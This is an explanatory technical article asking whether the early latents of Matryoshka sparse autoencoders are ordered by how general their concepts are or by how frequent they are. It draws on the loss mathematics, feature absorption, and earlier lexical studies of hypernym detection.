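# Frequency and abstraction in the ordering of Matryoshka sparse autoencoder latents

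## What is a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, and what is claimed about its first latents?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into units, called latents, that a person can inspect and perhaps name. A Matryoshka SAE is a variant whose latents are ordered. According to most descriptions of the method, the first latents stand for general concepts and the later ones for specific concepts. The first latents also tend to fire more often, and it is not obvious whether generality or frequency puts them first.

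A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. The list at a given layer is called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers often use, this vector has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely matches a single concept. SAE research assumes that the model instead represents concepts as directions, called features, in the space of activation vectors. It also assumes that the model has many more features than the vector has entries, and that only a few features are present in any one vector.

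An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder maps an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, almost all zeros:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x})$$

The decoder then maps that list back to an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

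Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is a latent. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and usually small positive ones too. A latent fires on an input when its value after $\sigma$ is above zero. Each latent's column in $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of the firing latents' decoder directions, each scaled by its latent's value, plus a constant. Training lowers the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ while keeping the number of latents that fire on each input small. The average of this number across inputs is the SAE's L0.

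In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used BatchTopK, one of several ways to keep L0 low, for their main experiments. BatchTopK keeps the $B \times K$ largest latent values in a batch of $B$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. Each token therefore has $K$ active latents on average, but the number can vary between tokens. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. Their largest SAEs had 65,536 latents, with L0 between 20 and 320.

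### Why a wide SAE loses general concepts

Punctuation mark is a parent concept and comma is its child, because every comma is a punctuation mark but many punctuation marks are not commas. Suppose that the activation vector for a comma is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are orthogonal unit vectors, $\mathbf{p}$ is common to all punctuation marks, and $\mathbf{c}$ is specific to commas. An SAE with one latent for $\mathbf{p}$ and another for $\mathbf{c}$ reconstructs the comma exactly, using two active latents. An SAE whose comma latent has $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ as its decoder direction reconstructs it equally well with one. Since training favours fewer active latents, the SAE tends to learn the second arrangement, in which the punctuation latent does not fire on commas.

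This is absorption, a failure that David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. The general latent remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. In a standard example, a latent fires on words beginning with E except "Elephant", which has its own latent. If periods, question marks and the other punctuation marks all get their own latents too, the parent latent has nothing left to fire on, which researchers call feature splitting. The direction $\mathbf{p}$ is then present only as a component of each child latent's decoder direction, so someone reading the list of active latents couldn't tell that the model treats commas and periods as the same kind of thing.

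Greater width makes both failures worse, because each additional latent is another chance to replace a pair of active latents with one. Bussmann and colleagues show this in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match did not fire on Lily, because a separate Lily latent fired instead. The narrow SAE had a latent for the general concept but none for Lily alone. Training several SAEs of different widths would give a researcher both kinds of latent, but the researcher would have to train them all and then match their latents.

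### The Matryoshka loss

A Matryoshka SAE puts the narrow and the wide dictionaries inside one another. The designer chooses prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full number of latents. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the input on their own, so must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| \mathbf{x} - \left( \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{1:m_i}\,\mathbf{f}_{1:m_i}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} \right) \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

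The subscript $1{:}m_i$ means that only the first $m_i$ latents and their decoder directions are used. The last term is a standard auxiliary loss that reactivates latents that have stopped firing. With a single prefix containing all the latents, the formula reduces to the ordinary SAE loss.

The comma example shows how the additional terms are meant to work. If the punctuation latent is in the first prefix and the comma latent is in a later group, the first prefix has to reconstruct a comma without the comma latent. The squared error is 1 if the punctuation latent fires, because only $\mathbf{c}$ is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because all of $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ is missing. Absorption therefore adds one unit of error in every prefix that contains the parent but not the child, whereas it adds none in the ordinary SAE. The full dictionary can then use both latents, with the comma latent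 supplying only $\mathbf{c}$.

That uses two active latents instead of one, so reconstruction is slightly worse at a given L0. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for a plain BatchTopK SAE, while the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05.

The main Gemma-2-2B experiments used fixed prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. This orders the latents only between groups, so the "first latents" are the first group of 2,048. Latents 3 and 1,900, for example, are in all the same prefixes, so swapping them would not change the loss. A second version of the method draws new prefix lengths at random at every training step, from a distribution that favours short ones, which also orders individual latents. It performed about the same or slightly worse, and the paper recommends the fixed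 version.

The comma example also assumes that the parent is in the early group and the comma in the late one. It shows why the parent then keeps firing, but not why the two end up in those groups. Nor does it guarantee that the early latent contains only $\mathbf{p}$. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes latents that mix in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own.

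### Where the method came from and who uses it

The idea of ordering a network's units by training the early ones to work without the later ones is about ten years older than its use in SAEs. In 2014 Oren Rippel, Michael Gelbart and Ryan Adams proposed nested dropout, which picks a random cut-off during training and switches off every unit after it. In 2022 Aditya Kusupati and colleagues introduced Matryoshka representation learning, named after the Russian nesting dolls. To save computing power, they trained embeddings (vectors that summarise an image or a text) with a loss summed over several prefix lengths, so that a user could keep only the start of the vector and still have a usable embedding.

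In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima applied the Matryoshka approach to SAEs and published a version tested on the children's-story model. About a week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published a version tested on Gemma-2-2B, which they had developed independently of Nabeshima and given the same name. Nabeshima and Bussmann then became joint first authors of the 2025 paper.

The largest deployment so far is Gemma Scope 2, a collection of open SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models that Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December 2025. The announcement lists Matryoshka training among the techniques that help SAEs detect more useful concepts. The technical report, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes a collection that covers every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to about a million latents per SAE.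 Anyone who studies Gemma 3 with these SAEs is therefore working with ordered latents, even if they aren't interested in the order. For example, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used them in *Beyond a Bag of Features* to compare sets of active latents with human judgements about categories.

Other groups have put the method to different uses. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, predicted brain scans from Matryoshka latents. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the method to the vectors a recommender system uses to represent its items. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to extract a small core of latents that would stay useful across training runs.

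Matryoshka SAEs also have competitors. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares them with a design based on matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to building a hierarchy from shared prefixes at all, arguing that an error in an early latent carries over into every longer prefix that reuses it.

### What the descriptions have in common

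Supporters and critics describe the early latents in much the same words, with a few telling differences.

| Source | Description of the early latents | Property it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | "general, widely applicable features"; elsewhere "abstract" | generality, though "widely applicable" could mean either |
| *From Flat to Hierarchical* | "general features" | generality |
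| Zhao and colleagues | "more general concepts" | generality |
| *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* | "broad and general factors" | generality |
| Lepori and colleagues | "general, widely-applicable information" | generality, with the same ambiguity |
| Bolik and colleagues | "coarse, broadly reused latents" | both |
| Martin-Linares and Ling | "broad, high-frequency features" | both |
| McDougall and colleagues | more important for reconstruction, and so more frequent | frequency |

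A concept can be wide because it is general, covering many kinds of thing, or because it is frequent, appearing on many tokens. Punctuation mark is both, so it makes a poor test case. Comma is extremely frequent but covers only one kind of thing. Deception covers lies, bluffs, forged signatures and camouflage, but is far rarer than the comma in ordinary text. A phrase such as "broad, high-frequency" fits punctuation mark, but it is unclear how it applies to comma or deception.

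McDougall and colleagues give the most explicit explanation for the order, and it does not rely on generality. They expect the early latents to matter most for reconstruction. A latent's total contribution is its firing frequency multiplied by its average contribution when it fires, so they also expect early latents to fire more often. They found this in the SAEs they checked, although the latents are not strictly sorted by frequency. Bussmann and colleagues also report higher firing rates among early latents, which they attribute to those latents being used in several reconstruction terms at once.

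There are two candidate explanations for why a latent comes early. The frequency explanation is that it fires often and so reduces squared error a lot. Its generality is a by-product, since a parent concept is present whenever any of its children is. The abstraction explanation is that the latent represents a general concept, and that it would come early even in competition with an equally frequent narrow concept. Both explanations predict that a latent for punctuation marks will come before one for commas. Their predictions differ for a pair such as deception and the name of one football club, if the two occur equally often and with equal strength. The abstraction explanation predicts that deception will come first, while the frequency explanation gives no reason to expect either order.

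How well breadth can be distinguished from frequency depends partly on what counts as one training example. In the recommender study, each example is an item. If training draws every item equally often, a latent's firing frequency is the share of items it covers, so breadth and frequency are nearly the same quantity. The design of Zhao and colleagues separates them somewhat. They train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, so that "Truck" and "Jeep" can share a higher-level unit for "Vehicle". Each direction counts once in the average loss, however many inputs its latent fires on, but a latent that stays silent throughout a batch is left out of that batch's loss.

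Whether position follows generality or frequency determines where a user of the finished SAE should look for a latent. Suppose an auditor wants the latent for deception in a dictionary of 65,536. If position follows generality, it makes sense to start with the first 2,048 latents, about 3% of the dictionary. But if it follows frequency, the latent for a rare general concept is probably among the other 63,488, and an auditor who searched only the first group might conclude that the SAE has no such latent. Some procedures already consider only early latents. Martin-Linares and Ling choose their reusable core, which ends up with 197 latents, only from those used in the smallest reconstruction, so a useful latent in a later group cannot enter the core during that training cycle.

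Lepori and colleagues base a scientific conclusion on the order of the latents. Their Matryoshka SAE had about 32,000 latents, and the models that best predicted activity in the brain's language areas drew disproportionately on the first 128, or 0.4% of the total. They infer that these areas respond to the general features of language. If the order reflects frequency, the result would instead mean that the areas respond to whatever is common in text, which is a less surprising finding. They did check that the later groups had enough active latents to be usable as predictors, which rules out the simplest version of this concern. But only some of the early latents they list as frequent predictors could be considered general concepts, such as latent 79, which fires on descriptions of places and scenes, and latent 94, which fires on public figures involved in events. Latent 49 fires on possessive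 pronouns, a short list of very common words, and latents 44 and 71 fire on the first token of a text, whatever it is.

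## Why is a parent concept at least as frequent as its children, and what does that leave open?

A parent concept is at least as frequent as any of its children in every body of text, which is why a general concept like "punctuation mark" is also frequent.

To see why, take some text and note which concepts are present on each token. Every token with the child concept also has the parent concept, so the parent's tokens consist of the child's tokens and a remainder:

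$$\Pr(\text{parent}) = \Pr(\text{child}) + \Pr(\text{parent without child}) \ge \Pr(\text{child})$$

The remainder cannot be negative, so the parent is at least as frequent as the child. The two are equally frequent only when the remainder is zero, meaning the parent never occurs without that child. For example, if the comma were the only punctuation mark in a corpus, the concepts "punctuation" and "comma" would be present on the same tokens.

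If a parent has several children that exclude each other, as commas and periods do, the parent is at least as frequent as all of them combined. The inequality also holds at each step down a branch, so animal is at least as frequent as mammal, and mammal is at least as frequent as dog. Apart from ties, sorting concepts by frequency therefore orders every branch from general to specific without using any information about meaning.

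The proof requires only that one set of tokens contains the other. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use a slightly looser definition, in which a child's presence typically implies its parent's. Under this definition, tennis is a parent of tennis racket, although a racket is not a kind of tennis. Because the implication can have exceptions, a child can be slightly more frequent than its parent. If the parent is present on 90% of the child's tokens, for example, it must be at least 0.9 times as frequent as the child. A purely statistical definition can also pick up coincidences. When Grandien and colleagues build hierarchies by checking which latents fire together, some of the resulting groups contain latents that have nothing else in common.

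### The converse fails for most pairs

Commas are more frequent than mentions of animals in most text, but "comma" is not a parent of "animal". The two concepts are on different branches, and a taxonomy does not rank concepts across branches.

In most pairs of concepts, neither is above the other. For example, a taxonomy with one top concept, ten children, and ten grandchildren under each child has 111 concepts, which form 6,105 pairs. One concept is above the other in only 210 of those pairs, or about 3%. Frequency ranks the two concepts in every pair unless they are equally frequent.

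Finding that parents come before their children therefore covers only the 3% of pairs on which ordering by frequency and ordering by generality must agree. Evidence to separate the two explanations has to come from the other 97%, and using those pairs requires a definition of generality that can compare concepts on different branches.

### What "general" could mean

If generality means the share of tokens on which a concept is present, it is the same as frequency, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two puts a latent first. Some well-known measures come close to this definition. Philip Resnik (1995) proposed measuring the information content of a term as $-\log p(t)$, where $p(t)$ is how often the term occurs, so a frequent term automatically counts as uninformative. Herbelot and Ganesalingam (2013) object in *Measuring semantic content in distributional vectors* that "time" is more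 frequent than "thing" in a large corpus of British English, and "man" more frequent than "part", although time and man are the more precise concepts.

Generality can instead mean the number of kinds a concept covers, or its height in a taxonomy. Both definitions rank a parent at least as high as its child, but neither depends on how often a concept occurs. Height is the cruder measure because it depends on how many intermediate levels the taxonomy's makers chose to include. WordNet, a hand-built database of English words that many of the studies below use, has levels such as carnivore and mammal between dog and animal.

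The following invented figures for 1,000 tokens of text show how kinds and occurrences can diverge.

| Concept | Occurrences | Kinds among them |
|---|---|---|
| punctuation mark | 120 | 8 |
| comma | 50 | 1 |
| animal | 30 | 20 |
| dog | 11 | 1 |

Punctuation mark ranks above comma and animal ranks above dog in both columns, as a parent must rank above its child here. Comma ranks above animal by occurrences, 50 to 30, but animal ranks above comma by kinds, 20 to 1. The order of animal and punctuation mark also differs between the columns, even though both are parents.

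If an SAE trained on such text put the comma feature before the animal feature, and both were equally strong when present, that would show that 20 extra occurrences can outweigh 19 extra kinds, but not that the number of kinds has no effect. Testing the latter would require the two concepts to be equally frequent, which an experimenter could achieve by removing 20 of the commas.

The number of kinds depends on how finely a taxonomy divides them. The table treats commas as one kind, but a grammarian might separate commas in lists from commas between clauses, and a breeder would divide dogs by breed. The experimenter has to fix the taxonomy before looking at the latents, since otherwise almost any early latent could be made to look general.

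Frequency can also bias a count of kinds through the sample. A concept that occurs five times can show at most five kinds, so a rare general concept will look narrow in a small corpus. Comparing the same number of occurrences of each concept, say 30 commas and 30 animals, removes this bias. A plain count also treats a species that occurs once like one that occurs eleven times. In the table, 11 of the 30 animals are dogs. If the other 19 species occur once each, a standard correction for uneven shares (the exponential of their entropy) gives about 12 effective kinds instead of 20.

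Another approach avoids counting kinds and measures how different a concept's instances are from each other. Grandien and colleagues do this for latents trained on images. They take the inputs $x_i$ on which a latent fires, represent each as a vector $e(x_i)$ produced by an image model, and average the similarity over pairs of inputs:

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \text{sim}\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j}$$

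Here $a_i$ is the latent's value on input $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sim is cosine similarity. A high score indicates a specific latent and a low score an abstract one. Because the score is an average, a latent that fired twice as often on the same mixture of images would score about the same. But a latent that fired at random on unrelated images would also get a low score, so the score is useful only for latents that a person can already interpret.

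### The frequency of a concept and the frequency of its latent

The inequality is about how often concepts occur, whereas SAE researchers usually measure how often latents fire. It implies the same ordering for latents only if two further conditions hold.

Every mention of a dog is a mention of a mammal, so the mammal concept is at least as frequent as the dog concept. The same ordering is guaranteed for the language model's features only if the model represents the parent whenever it represents the child, which it may not do. If its activation vector contains a mammal direction only in passages about biology, the mammal feature may be rarer than the dog feature.

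The SAE's latent also has to fire whenever the parent feature is present, and absorption can prevent this. Suppose the 120 punctuation marks in the table are 50 commas, 45 periods and 25 others. If the comma latent absorbs all the commas, the punctuation latent fires only 70 times, still more than the comma latent's 50. If a period latent then absorbs the periods, the punctuation latent fires 25 times, half as often as the comma latent. If only one child latent absorbs its cases, the order reverses once those cases make up more than half of the parent's occurrences.

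Activation thresholds can have a similar effect. A parent feature may be present too weakly for its latent to reach the threshold. The model may also have stronger evidence for the child than for the parent. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a picture of an egg. Their hierarchy puts egg under chicken, but a model can be surer that the picture shows an egg than that the egg has anything to do with chickens. They also found a softer form of absorption, in which the parent latent keeps firing but its value tends to fall as the child's rises. A threshold would turn some of these weakened values into zeros. In their experiments, Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but remained susceptible to the soft form.

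One of their measures shows how much of the inequality is left for a given pair of latents. It is the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent latent fires too. If this share is $s$, then

$$\Pr(\text{parent latent fires}) \ge s \cdot \Pr(\text{child latent fires})$$

With $s = 1$ the original inequality returns. With $s = 0.5$, a parent latent could fire half as often as its child.

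Matryoshka training should make the parent latents in the early groups fire more often, because it reduces absorption. In the punctuation example, the parent latent might fire 25 times in an ordinary SAE and 120 times in a Matryoshka SAE on the same text, which contains 120 punctuation marks. The high firing rates that researchers have found among early latents may therefore be partly a result of their position. To test whether frequency determines position, an experimenter would do better to count how often the concept appears in labelled text than how often the trained latent fires.

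### Words can break the inequality

"Mammal" is a rarer word than "dog", although every dog is a mammal. The concept mammal is present wherever someone mentions a dog, but the word usually isn't, because speakers tend to choose the more specific term. *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations* (Santus, Lenci and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a sentence about something that barked all night. "Animal" and "mammal" would both be accurate, but a reader expects "dog". So a latent that fires only on the word "mammal" can fire less often than a latent for dogs, even without absorption.

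Computational linguists encountered the confusion between frequency and generality well before anyone trained an SAE. They wanted a program to decide which of two related words is more general, such as "animal" (the hypernym) over "dog" (its hyponym). The simplest rule is to choose the more frequent word. This rule would never be wrong for concepts, apart from ties, but for words its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the more general word is also more frequent.

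*Characterising Measures of Lexical Distributional Similarity* (Weeds, Weir and McCarthy, 2004) tested a more elaborate method, which described each of 2,000 nouns by the verbs that take it as a direct object. "Dog" and "animal" share a context, for example, because both can be the object of "feed". A general noun should occur in most of the contexts of a specific one, and in others too. For each pair, the method calculated what share of each noun's contexts the other noun also had, giving more weight to contexts closely tied to the noun. It predicted that the noun with the larger share was the hyponym, the more specific of the two. On 20,415 pairs from WordNet, this method got the direction right in 71% of cases and the frequency rule in 70%. Santus and colleagues later described the 71% as not significantly better than the frequency rule.

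Weeds and colleagues had already found a likely reason. A frequent noun has more chances to appear in any given context, so it tends to cover the contexts of other nouns whether or not it is more general. When they looked for the nouns that covered most of a target noun's contexts, almost all came from the frequent half of their list, even when the target was rare. They took this as support for a link between frequency, breadth of context and generality of meaning, but the result leaves open whether breadth of context adds anything beyond frequency.

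Herbelot and Ganesalingam used a measure from information theory to compare the words found near a target word with the words found in the language as a whole. They expected the two distributions to differ less for a general word. The measure correctly identified the more general word in 79.4% of 1,279 pairs, against 80.8% for frequency. One of its errors was the pair "beer" and "beverage". "Beverage" covers many drinks, but it tends to appear near particular words, such as "food", "wine", "coffee" and "tea". They concluded that the way people use a word may not reveal how many things it covers.

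### Measures that depart from frequency

Enrico Santus and three co-authors tried to get away from word counts with SLQS, a measure they introduced in *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy* (2014). It looks at the company a word keeps instead of at how often the word occurs. For each word, the program takes the context words most strongly associated with it, often the top 50. It then calculates the entropy of each context word, which is high when that context word itself appears alongside many different words. The median of these entropies is the word's score $E$, and the comparison between words $x$ and $y$ is

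$$\text{SLQS}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{E_x}{E_y}$$

A positive result means that $y$ is the more general word. The idea is that "animal" tends to occur with unspecific words such as "eat", and "dog" with more specific ones such as "bark".

SLQS did well in early tests, choosing the right word in 87% of 1,277 pairs from BLESS, a test set built around 200 everyday concrete nouns. Kiela, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Image Generality for Lexical Entailment Detection*, found that the frequency rule was right for 58% of the full set of 1,337 BLESS pairs. The slight difference between the two samples is hardly enough to explain the 29-point gap.

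Kiela and colleagues also proposed a measure that uses no text. They collected Google image results for each word, converted the images to vectors with an image-recognition network, and calculated the average distance between the vectors. Pictures for "animal" show many different creatures, so they vary more than pictures for "owl". Choosing the word with the more varied pictures as the more general one was right for 88% of the BLESS pairs. The measure is close to the similarity score that Grandien and colleagues later used for latents, and it shows that generality can be measured without word frequency. The method depends partly on how Google diversifies its results, and it was least accurate for words close together in WordNet, where the difference in generality is small.

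But BLESS is an easy test for such measures. In *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016), Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg compared many measures on four datasets. Their main task was to distinguish hypernym pairs from pairs with other relations, such as part and whole, so they were not testing the frequency rule. They point out that BLESS has few distinct hypernyms, many of them very broad words like "animal" and "object". The part they used for testing had 1,185 pairs but only 129 hypernyms, so a measure can do well there by picking out a small set of broad words. The generality measures did poorly on another dataset with more specific hypernyms, such as "strangeness" for "quirk". In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan found that SLQS also did poorly at first on a dataset with rarer terms. They concluded that it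 mainly detects how specific related terms are, rather than the hypernym relation itself.

Shwartz and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem in classifiers trained on labelled examples. One classifier separated hypernym pairs from random pairs almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.995 on its 100 highest-ranked pairs. When they added 139 mismatched pairs, such as "rifle" and "animal", the classifier labelled 121 of them as hypernym pairs, and the precision fell to 0.575. It had learned which words are usually hypernyms of something and made little use of the other word. Similarly, an SAE latent with a broad-sounding label is not necessarily the parent of any particular latent that comes after it.

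### What remained after sorting pairs by frequency

Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021), in *More than just Frequency?*, made the most direct check. They tested the frequency rule and four published measures on 106,397 English noun pairs from WordNet, using word counts from a web corpus of about 1.9 billion words. The rule was right for 73% of pairs. Three of the measures scored between 72% and 73% and mostly agreed with the rule. The fourth, SLQS, scored 65%. Results were similar in German, though SLQS came closer to the rule.

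| Study | Word pairs | Frequency rule | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds and colleagues | 20,415 from WordNet | 70% | 71% (shared contexts) |
| Herbelot and Ganesalingam | 1,279 from WordNet | 81% | 79% (difference from the language as a whole) |
| Kiela and colleagues | 1,337 from BLESS | 58% | 88% (variety of images) |
| Bott and colleagues | 106,397 from WordNet | 73% | 65% (SLQS) |
| Bott and colleagues | 1,337 from BLESS | 62% | 72% (SLQS) |

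The rule that the more general word is the more frequent one failed for roughly a quarter of the WordNet pairs that Bott and colleagues used. It did better on English compounds, which they analysed separately, where it was right 93% of the time. A compound such as "lapdog" is almost bound to be rarer than "dog".

Bott and colleagues sorted the pairs by how much more frequent the general word was and divided them into ten equal groups, rather than equalising the frequencies within each pair. In the first seven groups, the general word was always more frequent, so the frequency rule was right by construction, and the three similar measures were almost always right too. In the eighth group, the specific word was more frequent in some pairs, and all four measures became less accurate. In the last two groups, where the specific word was clearly more frequent, all four were mostly wrong. The three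 similar measures had evidently been tracking mostly frequency, regardless of the theory behind them.

SLQS did worse than the others in the first seven groups but better in the last two. Bott and colleagues correctly conclude that it makes correct predictions where frequency fails, but this is limited evidence for SLQS because random guessing would also correct about half of the frequency rule's mistakes. They also tested the rule that the shorter word is more general, which corrected many of those mistakes despite scoring 47% overall, slightly worse than chance. SLQS does better than chance overall and beats frequency by about ten points on BLESS, so it probably picks up some generality that frequency misses, but it is hard to tell how much from a dataset with so few distinct hypernyms.

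The last two groups were the informative ones, and they existed only because a specific word can be more frequent than a more general one. A child concept is never more frequent than its parent, so a test that sets generality against frequency in a Matryoshka SAE has to compare concepts on different branches, such as animal and comma.

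## What does the training loss reward in an early position?

The Matryoshka loss ranks the comma and animal features by how much each one reduces squared error. That reduction depends on how often the feature is present and how strong it is when present. Covering many kinds of thing can make a concept frequent, but it has no separate effect on the reduction.

### The error that a feature saves

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out the simplest case for an ordinary SAE. They assume that features have orthogonal directions, that each feature is either absent or present with a magnitude of 1, and that each latent serves a single feature. A feature present on a share $p$ of inputs then adds $p$ to the average loss if it has no latent, but only $\lambda p$ if it has one, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for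 one active latent. With $N$ latents, the loss is therefore lowest when they represent the $N$ most frequent features.

A prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is itself a small SAE, so the same reasoning applies to the first 2,048 latents. But real features differ in magnitude, which Michaud and colleagues leave out. The extension below is not in their paper, but it takes only a few more lines. Suppose that every activation vector is a sum of features,

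$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j z_j\, m_j\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

where the $\mathbf{d}_j$ are orthogonal unit vectors, $m_j$ is the feature's magnitude, and $z_j$ is 1 with probability $p_j$ and 0 otherwise. If a prefix has no latent for feature $j$, the squared error in that direction is $m_j^2$ when the feature is present and zero when it is absent. On average, leaving the feature out costs

$$C_j = p_j\, m_j^2$$

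This is the feature's reconstruction contribution. If the magnitude varies between inputs, $m_j^2$ becomes the mean squared magnitude when the feature is present.

The decoder bias, the constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, can recover part of this cost. If it contains the feature's mean, $p_j m_j$, the remaining error is $(1-p_j)m_j$ when the feature is present and $p_j m_j$ when it is absent. The average squared error is then

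$$p_j(1-p_j)^2 m_j^2 + (1-p_j)p_j^2 m_j^2 = p_j(1-p_j)\,m_j^2$$

*Feature Hedging* includes an experiment in which this happens. The data had two independent features of magnitude 1, present on 25% and 20% of inputs, and the SAE had only one latent. The latent learned the first feature, and the bias learned the second with a magnitude of 0.2, its mean. Leaving out the second feature therefore added 0.16 to the loss instead of 0.20.

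In a Matryoshka SAE, all prefixes share one bias. Adding a constant to the bias to make up for a missing feature reduces error in a short prefix but increases it in a longer one that already has a latent for the feature. With the best shared bias, the error from leaving out a feature therefore falls somewhere between the two formulas. For a feature active on 1% of tokens, the formulas differ by only 1%. For very dense features, the difference is large enough to change the order. With the full correction, leaving out a feature active on 90% of tokens adds an error of $0.09m^2$, less than the $0.16m^2$ for an equally strong feature active on 20% of tokens.

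If feature $j$'s latent is in group 3, the first two prefixes exclude it, so the feature adds $2C_j$ to the loss. In group 1 it adds nothing. Swapping feature $a$ in group 1 with feature $b$ in group 3 changes the loss by $2(C_a - C_b)$, which lowers it whenever $C_b > C_a$. The loss is lowest when the groups are in decreasing order of contribution, and it has no term for generality.

*Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) proves a similar order for a simpler kind of network. If the network has a linear decoder with orthonormal directions and is trained with random cut-offs, it recovers the principal components of the data in decreasing order of variance. For a feature that is either present or absent, the variance along its direction is $p(1-p)m^2$, the same as its contribution after the bias correction. The theorem does not cover SAEs, which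 have more latents than dimensions and let only a few of them fire.

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that is closer to the Matryoshka case and seems to support ordering by frequency alone. They study the ordered SAE, a stricter design in which a prefix can end after any latent. They conclude that, under idealised conditions, the loss is lowest when the true features are ordered by firing frequency. They prove that any solution must be a reordering of the true features, but then assume the frequency order without comparing the losses of different orders.

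The conclusion fails when magnitudes differ. Suppose two orthogonal features never occur together, and one appears on 30% of inputs with magnitude 1 while the other appears on 10% with magnitude 10. If the first latent represents the frequent feature, the one-latent prefix has an error of $0.1 \times 10^2 = 10$. If it represents the rarer one, the error is 0.3. In the simulated data of Wang and colleagues, all feature magnitudes come from the same distribution, so ordering by frequency and ordering by contribution give the same result.

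A feature may also take up more than one early latent. Michaud and colleagues consider features whose values form a curve or surface, such as a circle, instead of a single direction. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents, or with dozens that each fire on a smaller arc, and each added latent lowers the loss slightly. If such a feature is frequent enough, its tenth latent can reduce the error more than the first latent of a rare feature. In one simulation, where the most frequent feature was of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and in some of their artificial examples, extra latents stopped helping after the first few. If real SAEs do behave this way, the first group could contain many narrow latents that all represent one common feature.

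### When a child comes before its parent

A child feature has a larger contribution than its parent if

$$\left(\frac{m_{\text{child}}}{m_{\text{parent}}}\right)^2 > \frac{p_{\text{parent}}}{p_{\text{child}}}$$

This assumes that each latent represents only its own feature, and it ignores the bias correction. The right-hand side is never below 1, since a parent is at least as frequent as its child. A child that comes first must therefore be stronger than its parent, but not necessarily by much, because magnitude is squared. In the previous section's invented text, which has 120 punctuation marks and 50 commas, the comma feature would come first if it were more than 1.55 times as strong as the punctuation feature.

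David Chanin raised this possibility in the online discussion of Nabeshima's first version. In his example, the parent is present with probability 0.3 and magnitude 2, and the child with probability 0.15 and magnitude 10. The parent contributes $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ and the child $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. The child contributes more because its squared magnitude is 25 times the parent's, while the parent is only twice as frequent. With the bias correction, the contributions become 0.84 and 12.75, so the child still comes first.

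Chanin expected absorption to follow. Once the child has an early latent, that latent can also include the parent's direction, since the parent is always present when the child is. This lowers the loss by another $0.15 \times 2^2 = 0.6$ without an extra active latent. A separate parent latent can then lower the loss by only the remaining 0.6, half its original contribution, so it falls even further behind the child's latent. The Matryoshka loss discourages absorption only when some prefix contains the parent without the child, and no prefix does here.

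Chanin added that this might never happen in real language models. His example uses a child five times as strong as its parent, and how often models represent concepts that way is an empirical question. But the example shows that the loss does not rank by frequency alone, since even the guarantee that parents come before their children depends on magnitudes.

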